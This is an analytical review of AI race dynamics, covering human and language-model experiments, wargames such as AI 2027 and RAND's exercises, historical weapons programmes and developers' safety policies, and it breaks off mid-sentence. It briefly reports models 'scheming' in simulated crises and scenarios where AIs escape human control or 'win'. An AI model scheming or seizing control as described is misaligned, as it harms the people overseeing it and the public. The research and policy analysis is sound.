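The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In the most detailed model, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe move in the previous round is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.8. A player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one. The coefficient is larger in models without interaction terms, between 0.83 and 0.86, but falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of model the researchers had preregistered. That model gives each pair its own baseline, so when both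 members of a pair are reckless throughout, less of their behavior is counted as imitation.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed model, being one step further ahead has a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), which would lower a 50% chance of an unsafe move to about 43%. Without the player's first move in the model, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). In the two models without interaction terms, the coefficient is positive.

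The figure of −0.296 also applies only to players who had just made a safe move against a rival who had done the same. Adding the same model's interaction terms to this figure gives an estimate for each of the four combinations of the two players' previous moves. The last column shows how one extra step of lead would change the chance of an unsafe move for a player whose chance was 50%.

| Previous round | Effect of one extra step of lead | Chance of an unsafe move |
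|---|---|---|
| Both players safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both players unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

Players who had been safe tended to take more risks when they were behind, while those who had just been unsafe were, if anything, more likely to stay unsafe when they were ahead.

The rules may have produced part of the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to win earned more from unsafe moves and risked nothing. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, a laggard gambles because it still hopes to win. Earlier tournament experiments cited by Fernández Domingos and Han give some support for that hope as a motive. People in them often took more risks when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took more of the prize, although the results varied with the rules.

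None of these coefficients measures a causal effect, because a player's choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far, and the researchers did not assign anyone to be ahead or behind. A simple way to test imitation directly would be to have some players face a computer programmed to make an unsafe move at a random moment.

### What the experiment did not vary

Unsafe players in this experiment risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI accident might also hurt rivals or people outside the race. Shared harm might make people more careful because they care about others, or more reckless because they would bear only part of it. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

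The experiment also never varied the competition. Every player had one rival and the same prize, so the results don't show how people would have behaved alone or with less to win. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, but they changed only the level of risk. To test their advice, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some pairs to share the prize equally, or let them make binding promises before they start. The researchers suggest that future studies add monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown.

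The players were online volunteers who could earn at most £7 and had two minutes for each decision. Of the 471 people recruited, 28% did not finish. An executive who delays a model for a safety test has far more time to decide and far more money at stake, and answers to a board, customers and regulators. The experiment supports the claim that some people match a rival's risky move even when the risk is their own, but it gives no reason to expect developers to cut safety at similar rates.

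### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three versions of Google's Gemini Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and people 56%. The Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The language models also differed in how they reacted to risk. The table compares five of them with people and with the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for the game, run at its standard settings.

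| Share of unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The evolutionary model predicts that unsafe play will almost vanish at the highest risk, but people continued to play unsafely. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, came closer to that prediction than people did. It played unsafely in nearly every decision when the risk was low and in almost none when the risk was high.

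Similar averages can result from very different ways of playing. GPT-5.4-nano and people have nearly the same overall rate, for example, but people's choices depended mostly on what the rival had just done, while no single circumstance predicted the model's choices well. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven typical patterns of play and found human players in every one. Claude Opus 5 used only two patterns, both beginning with a safe move by each side, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

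Pham and colleagues varied the prompt's description of a company boss's attitude to risk in six steps, from very cautious to very daring. Moving from the first step to the last raised the share of unsafe moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitude to risk had almost no relation to play (a correlation of −0.015). The two findings are not directly comparable, because the researchers measured people's existing attitudes but told the models which attitude to adopt.

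It is uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly in only one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time and correctly updated the state of the race after a move 22% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B is much older and smaller than Claude Opus 5, so these scores may be a poor guide to the stronger models. But they show that a model can recite the rules and make plausible moves without keeping track of the race.

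### Adding more competitors

More rivals usually mean fewer precautions in the theories of Armstrong and Han. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano made them between 84% and 87% of the time at all three group sizes.

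The test found no steady increase, but this is only weak evidence against the theory. Adding a player also changed the earnings in each round and lengthened the prompt, and each combination of model, risk level and number of players had only ten races. The races also had no matched two-player version for comparison.

In the same races, when GPT-5-nano was given no description of the boss, it made unsafe moves in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the boss was described as daring, the pattern reversed, with unsafe moves in 50% of decisions when it was last and 63% when it was leading. Being ahead may not have caused the extra risk-taking, because unsafe moves are faster and players who make more of them tend to take the lead. The same problem makes it harder to interpret the human results, in which winners had made unsafe moves 16 percentage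 points more often than losers.

### If officials or developers ask models for advice

If two rival governments asked the same language model how to respond to each other's AI projects, they could receive nearly identical advice, whereas two groups of human advisers would probably disagree more. Uniform advice could help if the model recommended that both sides start cautiously, but it could also lead both to make the same mistake at the same time.

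The choice of model would matter too. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which models from different companies played the leaders. Claude managed escalation in a way that resembled how skilled people behave in a crisis, GPT showed an optimism that resembled wishful thinking, and Gemini schemed. The paper predicts that AI will play a growing part in urgent strategic decisions, such as choosing targets and judging how far a crisis has escalated, though perhaps not in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Its scenarios use fictional states and artificial rules for winning, so the models might behave differently if given real intelligence reports.

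Because the boss's description affected the models' advice, an official who wanted to race could describe the government as bold, receive a bold answer, and present it as independent analysis. An official who wanted to hold back could do the same by describing the government as cautious. No one in either study took advice from a model, so the influence on real decisions is unknown. Researchers could measure it by giving officials identical briefings, adding advice from different models, and comparing what the officials recommend.

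### Intelligence Rising

Unlike the experiments, simulation games let players bargain, threaten and change their minds. But they are less controlled, because each group plays differently and the facilitator has to decide on the spot whether an unexpected plan succeeds.

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about possible AI futures, players represent the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Drawing on 43 games over four years, the facilitators describe AI races as destabilising and regard international cooperation as crucial for avoiding catastrophe. They also report that players struggled to align the interests of companies and governments, and that AI capabilities in the game could change very quickly.

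These patterns fit the idea of linked races between companies and between states, but they come from the experience of the people who ran the game. A facilitator who expects races to be dangerous may remember the games that ended in disaster more clearly, or rule more strictly on a player's attempt to make AI safe. The game also starts with rival powers and valuable AI, so it can't test whether governments would choose to race if nobody had suggested it to them.

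The games are more informative about bargaining. If players who want to cooperate still fail, for instance because each suspects the other of hiding a project, designers can see which part of an agreement needs work. In a later game, designers could give players in half the groups a reliable way to inspect each other, then compare the results with the other half.

### AI 2027 and its exercises

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American developer automates AI research, and China steals one of its models to keep up. In one ending, the American project keeps racing and humans lose control of AI. In the other, it slows down and makes its AI safer.

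The scenario is a reasoned forecast written as a story. It shows how the parts of a theory could fit together, such as how a theft might make a government less willing to delay. But a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. If ten events must happen in turn, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

In early 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on measurable quantities was about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. The grades cover the opening of the scenario, and mainly its technical claims. They are not evidence for either ending, because both depend on how a few people in government and at the leading developer would behave under extreme pressure.

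In the project's tabletop exercises, participants play governments, developers and the AI itself. One person who played in two sessions described opposite outcomes. In the first, the US government was competent and deeply worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and humans easily stayed in control. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, while the other players behaved as one would normally expect, and the AIs won easily. The participant thought China had much less leverage than the United States.

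If that result held up in more games, who governed the leading state would matter a great deal. A worried government in the lagging state could not simply take over organising a pause, so a change of government in Washington could change the outcome of the race. Two sessions with different people can't establish this. The organisers also decided in advance how each government would think, so the games do not show how likely a real government is to think that way.

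### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has run a larger series of exercises called Day After AGI. Participants play the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. They receive news of a crisis, discuss what it means and recommend a response. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each run takes two hours, so the average group has about 13 players.

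The scenario closest to an AI race is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario after six runs. Players first learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Later, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

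The players' recommendations depended on how valuable they thought it was to be first. Those who believed that AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Players who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

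This fits the model of Roussel and colleagues, and it suggests that people in a realistic discussion find the same considerations persuasive. However, the players held these beliefs before the game. A person who already favours confrontation with China may also be more inclined to believe that AGI would give a lasting advantage, in which case the belief didn't cause the recommendation. RAND could test whether the belief affects recommendations by telling some groups that intelligence agencies expect the advantage to last and others that the agencies expect China to catch up within months.

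If recommendations depend so much on what individual officials believe about AGI, political instability could change a government's policy by replacing a few of them, even if the facts stayed the same. The players also wanted a way to check technical claims quickly, because they had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company had built AGI. A government that had just lost its AI experts would have to rely more on the word of the company, which would benefit from being believed.

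Predd and colleagues report that players often proposed investing capital and relaxing energy regulations to help developers. Some discussed giving developers access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would bring the state and the company closer together without a government takeover. The company asks for help in the scenario, so it is a poor test of nationalisation against a developer's will. That would raise other questions, such as whether key researchers would stay.

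All the players in Two Moonshots advise the American president, and the scenario sets China's actions, so the exercise can't show how two governments would react to each other's moves. It also opens with an alarming report that a rival has begun a crash programme, so it assumes a race from the start. Because all six groups responded to the same imagined crisis, the number that chose to race can't be used to estimate how often real governments would do so.

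Other RAND exercises simulate AI disasters rather than a race. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, summarize four runs of one such exercise. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 people in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic. Their players included senior government officials, analysts and subject experts, who are better stand-ins for real decision-makers than online volunteers. But the players had no money at stake and would not have to live with the consequences of their advice.

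RAND has also run exercises in Europe on AI safety and the use of AI for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that players needed international cooperation to deal with models that crossed borders, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Governments also depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. Shamir and colleagues recommend agreements that governments can activate quickly, and suggest using public funding and contracts to get more information from developers. Slow negotiations and dependence on developers for information would probably both be worse problems in a takeoff. However, the organisers set the pace of the crisis, so the exercises show what can go wrong at that pace, not how fast a real crisis would unfold.

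### Unrest in a game about something else

Fear of unrest played a larger part in a game designed to study animal welfare. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how the organisers adapted the AI 2027 exercise and assigned players to governments, AI developers, food companies, campaign groups and the media. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds in Warsaw over three hours.

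In the game described in *AGI × Animals Wargame*, moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside. Campaigners tried to mobilize large numbers of people, but political crackdowns hindered them, and governments threatened by war were more concerned with preventing public unrest. The paper concludes that the movement's standard tactics worked poorly under these conditions.

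A campaign to slow down AI could meet the same resistance. Leicht expects public anger to restrain developers, but a race could weaken that restraint, because a government that fears war might treat a mass protest against its AI programme as a threat to national security. The players in Warsaw were campaigners who had to imagine how a government under pressure would act, and the organisers called their own starting scenario amateur. The game still suggests a plausible mechanism, and it would be worth repeating with former ministers and police chiefs in the government roles.

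## Historical cases: dangerous weapons programmes in political crises

Nuclear weapons programmes have gone through coups, purges and the collapse of a state. Unlike players in a simulation game, the people in charge had to live with the results of their decisions. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) counts nine states that have built nuclear weapons. In four of them (France, China, Pakistan and the Soviet Union), a severe political crisis affected the security or control of those weapons. Sokolski warns that the circumstances were too different to yield specific policies, and that participants may have reason to embellish or lie. Nobody can rerun a programme without its crisis, so any claim that a coup hastened or delayed it is also a judgement about what would otherwise have happened.

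### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

The United States began work on an atomic bomb largely because physicists feared that Germany would build one first. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt of the danger. *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, but the Allies did not know this. Late in 1944, Allied investigators concluded from captured papers that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and supplied the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

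Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project because the German threat had gone. Officials had other reasons to continue. They hoped the bomb would make an invasion of Japan unnecessary. They had also spent about $2 billion and expected Congress to ask what the money had bought. Some were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though the story rests on Rotblat's memory. Many scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Historians still disagree about how much each reason mattered.

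The Manhattan Project did not slow down once its rival dropped out, as a competitor in the formal models would have. This suggests that fear of a rival can start a programme that then continues for other reasons. The comparison is limited, however, because the United States was still at war with Japan, which was not a serious competitor for the bomb.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A month later the Gaither Report, written by a committee advising President Dwight Eisenhower, urged a large missile build-up. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviets had decided against such a build-up in 1958, according to *Are you really in a race?*, but their leader, Nikita Khrushchev,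 boasted of mass production, which made the estimates easier to believe.

John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential election. Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes. But the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he was reluctant to reveal what they had found. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the country, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States was well ahead.

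The new estimate did not end the build-up. Kennedy's administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The United States would have built long-range missiles without the scare, so it is hard to say how many of the 1,000 were due to the mistake. But the supposed gap made a smaller force harder to defend politically. The Soviet Union was worried about the real American lead, and countering it was one of Khrushchev's motives for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

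*Are you really in a race?* treats both American programmes as mistakes that mainly sped up dangerous technology. This judgement fits the missile gap better than the Manhattan Project. Physicists in 1939 could not have known what Germany would decide three years later, and waiting for proof would have been disastrous if Germany had decided differently. The stronger criticism of the Manhattan Project concerns the months after the Allies learned what Germany had decided.

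### A French nuclear test during a coup

In 1961 France was testing nuclear devices near Reggan, a town in the Algerian Sahara. President Charles de Gaulle was moving towards independence for Algeria, and on the night of 21 April four generals seized Algiers to stop him. France's fourth test device was at Reggan, nearly ready to be detonated. Bruno Tertrais's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais uses memoirs, interviews and a document from the French Atomic Energy Commission to reconstruct what happened next.

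The commission had postponed the test to 1 May because the device needed more work. De Gaulle moved it forward, apparently within hours of learning of the coup. One of the rebels, General Maurice Challe, telephoned the commander of the tests, General Jean Thiry, and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels. Thiry hesitated for about a day, then detonated the device at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April. The rebel leaders had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew this.

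The test was a partial failure. Engineers had expected a yield of 6 to 18 kilotons, but it was between 0.7 and 1.2, according to a classified French report. The cause was unfinished preparations, according to one account. According to another, it was heat and sand-laden winds that would normally have made Thiry wait.

The motive is disputed. A 1968 account claimed that France exploded the device to keep it from the rebels, while the terrorism expert Brian Jenkins, after talking to former French officials, concluded that this never happened. Tertrais finds both versions too simple. He argues that de Gaulle wanted to show he was still in charge, and would have ordered the device destroyed immediately if he had feared its capture. But people at Reggan did worry about capture, because some of the troops there openly sympathized with the rebels. The rebels could hardly have used the device as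 a weapon, since it depended on machinery in the test tower, but they might have bargained with it.

The coup brought one test forward by about six days and probably helped to spoil it, but did not change the course of the programme. France carried out 13 more explosions in Algeria, according to the online magazine Jadaliyya. Eleven of them came after independence in 1962, because the peace agreement let France keep its test sites for several years.

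### China's programme in the Cultural Revolution

Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 and urged young Red Guards to attack officials he considered disloyal to the revolution. That September, engineers at the 221 Factory, the nuclear weapons research centre in Qinghai province, split into rival factions. In October, China's new missile force fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated parts of the country, and the warhead exploded as planned.

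In his chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, Mark Stokes links this flight to radical demands to speed up the programme and says some people thought nobody had authorized it. Nie Rongzhen, who led the programme, later called it "a somewhat risky assignment", which sounds more like an order from above than an unauthorized launch.

By early 1967 rival groups were threatening to take over China's nuclear sites. A faction led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy some of them, and the military commander of Xinjiang threatened to seize the test site at Lop Nur unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. In Qinghai, troops killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper building. Premier Zhou Enlai then imposed martial law on the province and put the army in charge of the 221 Factory. Three months later, on 17 June, China tested its first hydrogen bomb, only 32 months after its first atomic bomb.

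The Cultural Revolution clearly endangered China's nuclear weapons programme and may have hastened some tests, including one in December 1967 that largely failed. But there is little sign that it caused a long delay. China's leaders protected the programme, their most valued project, while much of the country fell into disorder.

The Cultural Revolution may also have made China's weapons slower to use. Starting in 1969, the army moved its central warhead store to tunnels in the mountains of Shaanxi province, and it kept most warheads away from their missiles. Stokes thinks fear of disorder shaped this system, but he had little evidence and offers other reasons for the move. Surveyors had considered the site as early as 1958, and in 1969 China also feared a Soviet attack.

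### The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991

The Soviet Union had its first scare in January 1990, when nationalists in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, reportedly tried to seize tactical nuclear weapons, which have a short range and are meant for use in battle. Nikolai Sokov describes the episode in Sokolski and Tertrais, drawing partly on anonymous interviews. In one account, a crowd blocked the take-off of a bomber that was meant to fly the weapons out, and the crew fired a cannon into the runway to scare people away. Many details are uncertain, but Moscow then withdrew its tactical weapons from most of the Soviet republics and had probably finished by the spring of 1991.

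On 18 August 1991, senior government officials who wanted to preserve the Soviet Union isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. They cut his communications and later took the portable console that he would have used to authorize a nuclear launch. He did not control it for about 73 hours. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff had similar consoles, and Sokov believes these gained full powers once the president was out of contact.

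The plotters put nuclear forces on higher alert on the morning of 19 August. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk recalled that ground staff loaded nuclear weapons onto the aircraft for the first time in his memory. Sokov suggests the plotters may have wanted to warn the West not to interfere. He fears they could have mistaken a harmless foreign move for a provocation.

Two chapters of the book disagree about how much control the plotters had. Tertrais writes that the heads of the rocket forces, air force and navy cut the plotters off from the launch system. Sokov replies, in effect, that the plotters could bypass these commanders, since the aircraft at Khabarovsk went on alert even though the head of the air force openly opposed the coup. Both accounts could be true if the commanders acted after the first orders went out. Too much about the launch system remains secret to establish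 whether the plotters could have launched missiles without a warning of an American attack.

The coup attempt increased the risk of nuclear war for a few days, but there is no evidence that it sped up or delayed weapons development. Its failure weakened the central government that was supposed to control the weapons.

### How the Soviet collapse helped to end a race

The nuclear arms race was already slowing before the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and in July 1991, a few weeks before the coup attempt, to reduce their long-range weapons. The collapse therefore helped to end the race but was not the only cause.

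The Soviet Union's political disintegration made nuclear cuts more urgent but also harder to carry out. On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev answered with similar cuts on 5 October. Sokov says that Bush mainly wanted to help Moscow gather its weapons in Russia. Bush also proposed a ban on land-based missiles with several warheads, which would have removed all the nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan and many of those in Ukraine. The Soviet government refused, at first because most of its force consisted of such missiles. When officials reconsidered, they doubted that Kazakhstan and Ukraine would let them take the weapons away.

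The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine had declared it would give them up, but its armed forces studied whether they could take control of the weapons and use them to deter Russia. Russian specialists thought Ukraine could gain operational control within nine months. But the long-range missiles could not hit targets as close as Moscow, and Ukraine lacked the money and industry to maintain an arsenal. President Leonid Kravchuk halted the withdrawal of tactical weapons in February 1992, but it resumed and was complete by May.

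The US Congress responded to the Soviet breakup with a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It initially allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million helping the former Soviet states secure and destroy weapons. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia. American money helped, as did diplomatic pressure and promises to respect the three countries' borders.

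The United States paid for some of Russia's safety measures instead of exploiting its weakness. American officials had more to fear from stolen weapons than from a Russian government that was no longer trying to keep up. Their fear of theft was reasonable, since in 1992 an insider at a Russian nuclear facility stole weapons-grade material without having a buyer, and the authorities discovered the loss by accident. The outcome might have been worse if the Russian government had still been determined to win the arms race, or if the United States had tried to break up Russia as well.

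### The biological weapons programme that grew after a ban

The Soviet biological weapons programme had expanded in secret during calmer times. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention banning them. The Soviet Union then enlarged its programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat.

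The convention did not provide for routine inspections, so Soviet officials who suspected the Americans of cheating could not check. Some participants later said they had believed the Americans were cheating. Others may have cared more about their jobs and budgets, or about having a weapon that nobody else had. As with the Manhattan Project, the work continued after the main rival had dropped out, but many of the Soviet participants may not have known that the Americans had stopped.

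Most of the growth of the Soviet biological weapons programme took place under the long and stable rule of Leonid Brezhnev. A leading scientist defected in 1989 and revealed the programme's scale, and Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992. Political change thus helped to expose a programme that stable government had helped to keep secret. The exposure was incomplete because Russia never fully opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

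### Do arms races lead to war?

Historians tend to choose cases in which something dramatic happened, so these examples cannot show how often a race ends badly. Political scientists have tried to measure this by comparing disputes that followed an arms race with disputes that did not. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, multiplied the rates at which two states were expanding their forces, so that his index was high only if both were arming quickly. He found that disputes after an arms race nearly always led to war, while other disputes almost never did.

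Diehl (1983), in his own *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate this result and found a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes and found a positive, statistically significant link each time. A teaching article, *simple tests for arms races war* (2025), reproduces these results and adds a test on a much larger set of confrontations between rival states. The table gives one of Sample's tests alongside the other results.

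| Study | War after an arms race | War without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| *simple tests for arms races war* | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's figures are the least reliable. He counted many pairs of countries from the two world wars as separate cases, so a single war could make the evidence look much stronger. His index may also have included one-sided build-ups. Sample found that leaving out the disputed world war pairs made little difference to her own results. The 2025 figures use a measure of military build-ups that its creator still considers provisional.

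The more careful studies suggest that war is two or three times as likely after an arms race, but that most disputes still end without war. Most wars also happen without an arms race. In the 2025 data, 180 of the 200 confrontations that became wars had no mutual build-up beforehand.

All these studies start with disputes and leave out arms races that never produced one, so they cannot show how likely an arms race is to lead to war. They also do not show that the arms races caused the wars, since governments that expect to fight have good reason to buy weapons. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious.

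### New democracies and war

In *Democratization and the Danger of War* (1995), Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that countries becoming more democratic fought more wars than countries whose form of government stayed the same. They argued that politicians in democratizing countries must compete for votes before courts, parties and the press are strong enough to restrain them, and that threatened elites often seek those votes by stirring up nationalism. They later limited the claim mainly to incomplete transitions in countries with weak institutions.

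Michael Ward and Kristian Gleditsch (1998) found that becoming more democratic usually makes war less likely, though reversals and erratic transitions make it more likely. Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson (2009) showed that very few countries of the kind Mansfield and Snyder described had gone to war. Mansfield and Snyder's result depended heavily on cases connected with the breakup of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War.

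Even if the theory is right, it applies only indirectly to an AI race between the United States and China, because neither is a new democracy. The missile gap is a closer parallel, at least for the United States. It shows that candidates in an established democracy can also win votes by warning that a foreign rival is ahead.

### What carries over to AI

Governments could misjudge an AI race as badly as the United States misjudged the missile gap. American intelligence needed about four years and a new kind of satellite to correct its estimate of Soviet missiles, even though missiles are large and sit on launch pads. Satellites can't detect better algorithms, so a mistake about a rival's AI could last even longer.

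Governments owned the nuclear programmes described here, so Zhou could put soldiers in charge of a weapons factory and de Gaulle could change the date of a test. Private AI developers might keep working at full speed while the government was in crisis. An AI researcher who resigned as Rotblat did could also join or start a competitor.

AI models are much easier to copy than bombs. Once the French device had exploded at Reggan, the rebels had nothing left to seize, and each warhead that Ukraine sent to Russia left one fewer in Ukraine. Deleting an AI model or sending it to another country achieves little if somebody has kept a copy. A programme like Nunn and Lugar's would therefore work better for the chips and data centres that run the most capable models than for the models themselves, because inspectors can count the hardware and its owners cannot duplicate it.

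The danger of losing control of an AI has no close parallel in these cases, not even in the anthrax leak. worldspiritsockpuppet's *ai as a trojan horse race* compares AI developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or hostile soldiers. The comparison does not show how likely the horses are to contain soldiers. But it weakens the argument for the Manhattan Project as applied to AI, because getting a technology before an enemy does protects a country only if the technology is safe to own.

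Nuclear technology also changed slowly enough to allow some delay. Thiry could hesitate for a day because the device stayed the same while he decided. The Soviet government took more than a year to bring its tactical weapons back from most of the republics, and finished only months before the coup attempt. If a government took that long to secure its developers' models during a takeoff, the developers might build far more capable ones in the meantime.

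## What developers have done under competition since 2025

The leading AI projects belong mostly to private companies, unlike the nuclear programmes of the Cold War, and these companies decide for themselves how long to test a model and when to release it. What they have promised, delayed and released since 2025 is the most direct evidence of how developers behave in a real race. It can show whether they consider their rivals when they set precautions and what happens when one of them slows down alone, but not how much competition has reduced safety, because there is no leading developer without rivals to compare them with.

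### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company requires before it releases a dangerous model. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" these requirements if a competitor releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

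This reasoning applies better to misuse than to loss of control. If hackers can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, strict limits on OpenAI's model protect fewer people. But a carelessly built OpenAI system would add its own risk of an accident, whatever the rival has done.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to its *voluntary commitments* page. In it, Anthropic promised to delay developing or releasing models that could cause a catastrophe. In February 2026 the company weakened that promise, saying it would hold such a model back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* takes this wording from a report by Axios.

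OpenAI's clause applies when a rival behaves dangerously, while Anthropic's applies when a rival catches up, even if that rival is more careful than Anthropic. Anthropic's clause is close to the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic also decides what counts as a significant lead. If a few months is not enough, the promise would seldom bind Anthropic, because Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely further apart than that.

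Outsiders normally have to guess how a developer would have behaved without rivals, but in these clauses the companies themselves describe what they would do with and without them. This is unusually good evidence that competition can lower precautions. It is not evidence that competition has done so, since a company can reserve a right and never use it.

### Shorter tests and late reports

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months for earlier ones. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months, while some testers of o3, which OpenAI released that April, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

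OpenAI's shorter tests could reflect both efficiency and corner-cutting. Automated tests can run in hours, but they check only for problems somebody has already thought of, and people need time to find new ones. To tell the two apart, an outsider would have to know whether the shorter tests missed dangers that longer ones would have caught, but OpenAI did not run the longer tests for comparison.

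Some safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said that the model was not at the frontier. Both companies relied on their own classification of their models. Outsiders cannot use a late report to object before a release, though a late report doesn't prove that the company tested late.

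### Breaches and pauses in 2026

Developers have sometimes held back products even when this hurt their competitive position. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic.

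More pauses followed a series of security breaches. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* gives the dates on which the companies made them public:

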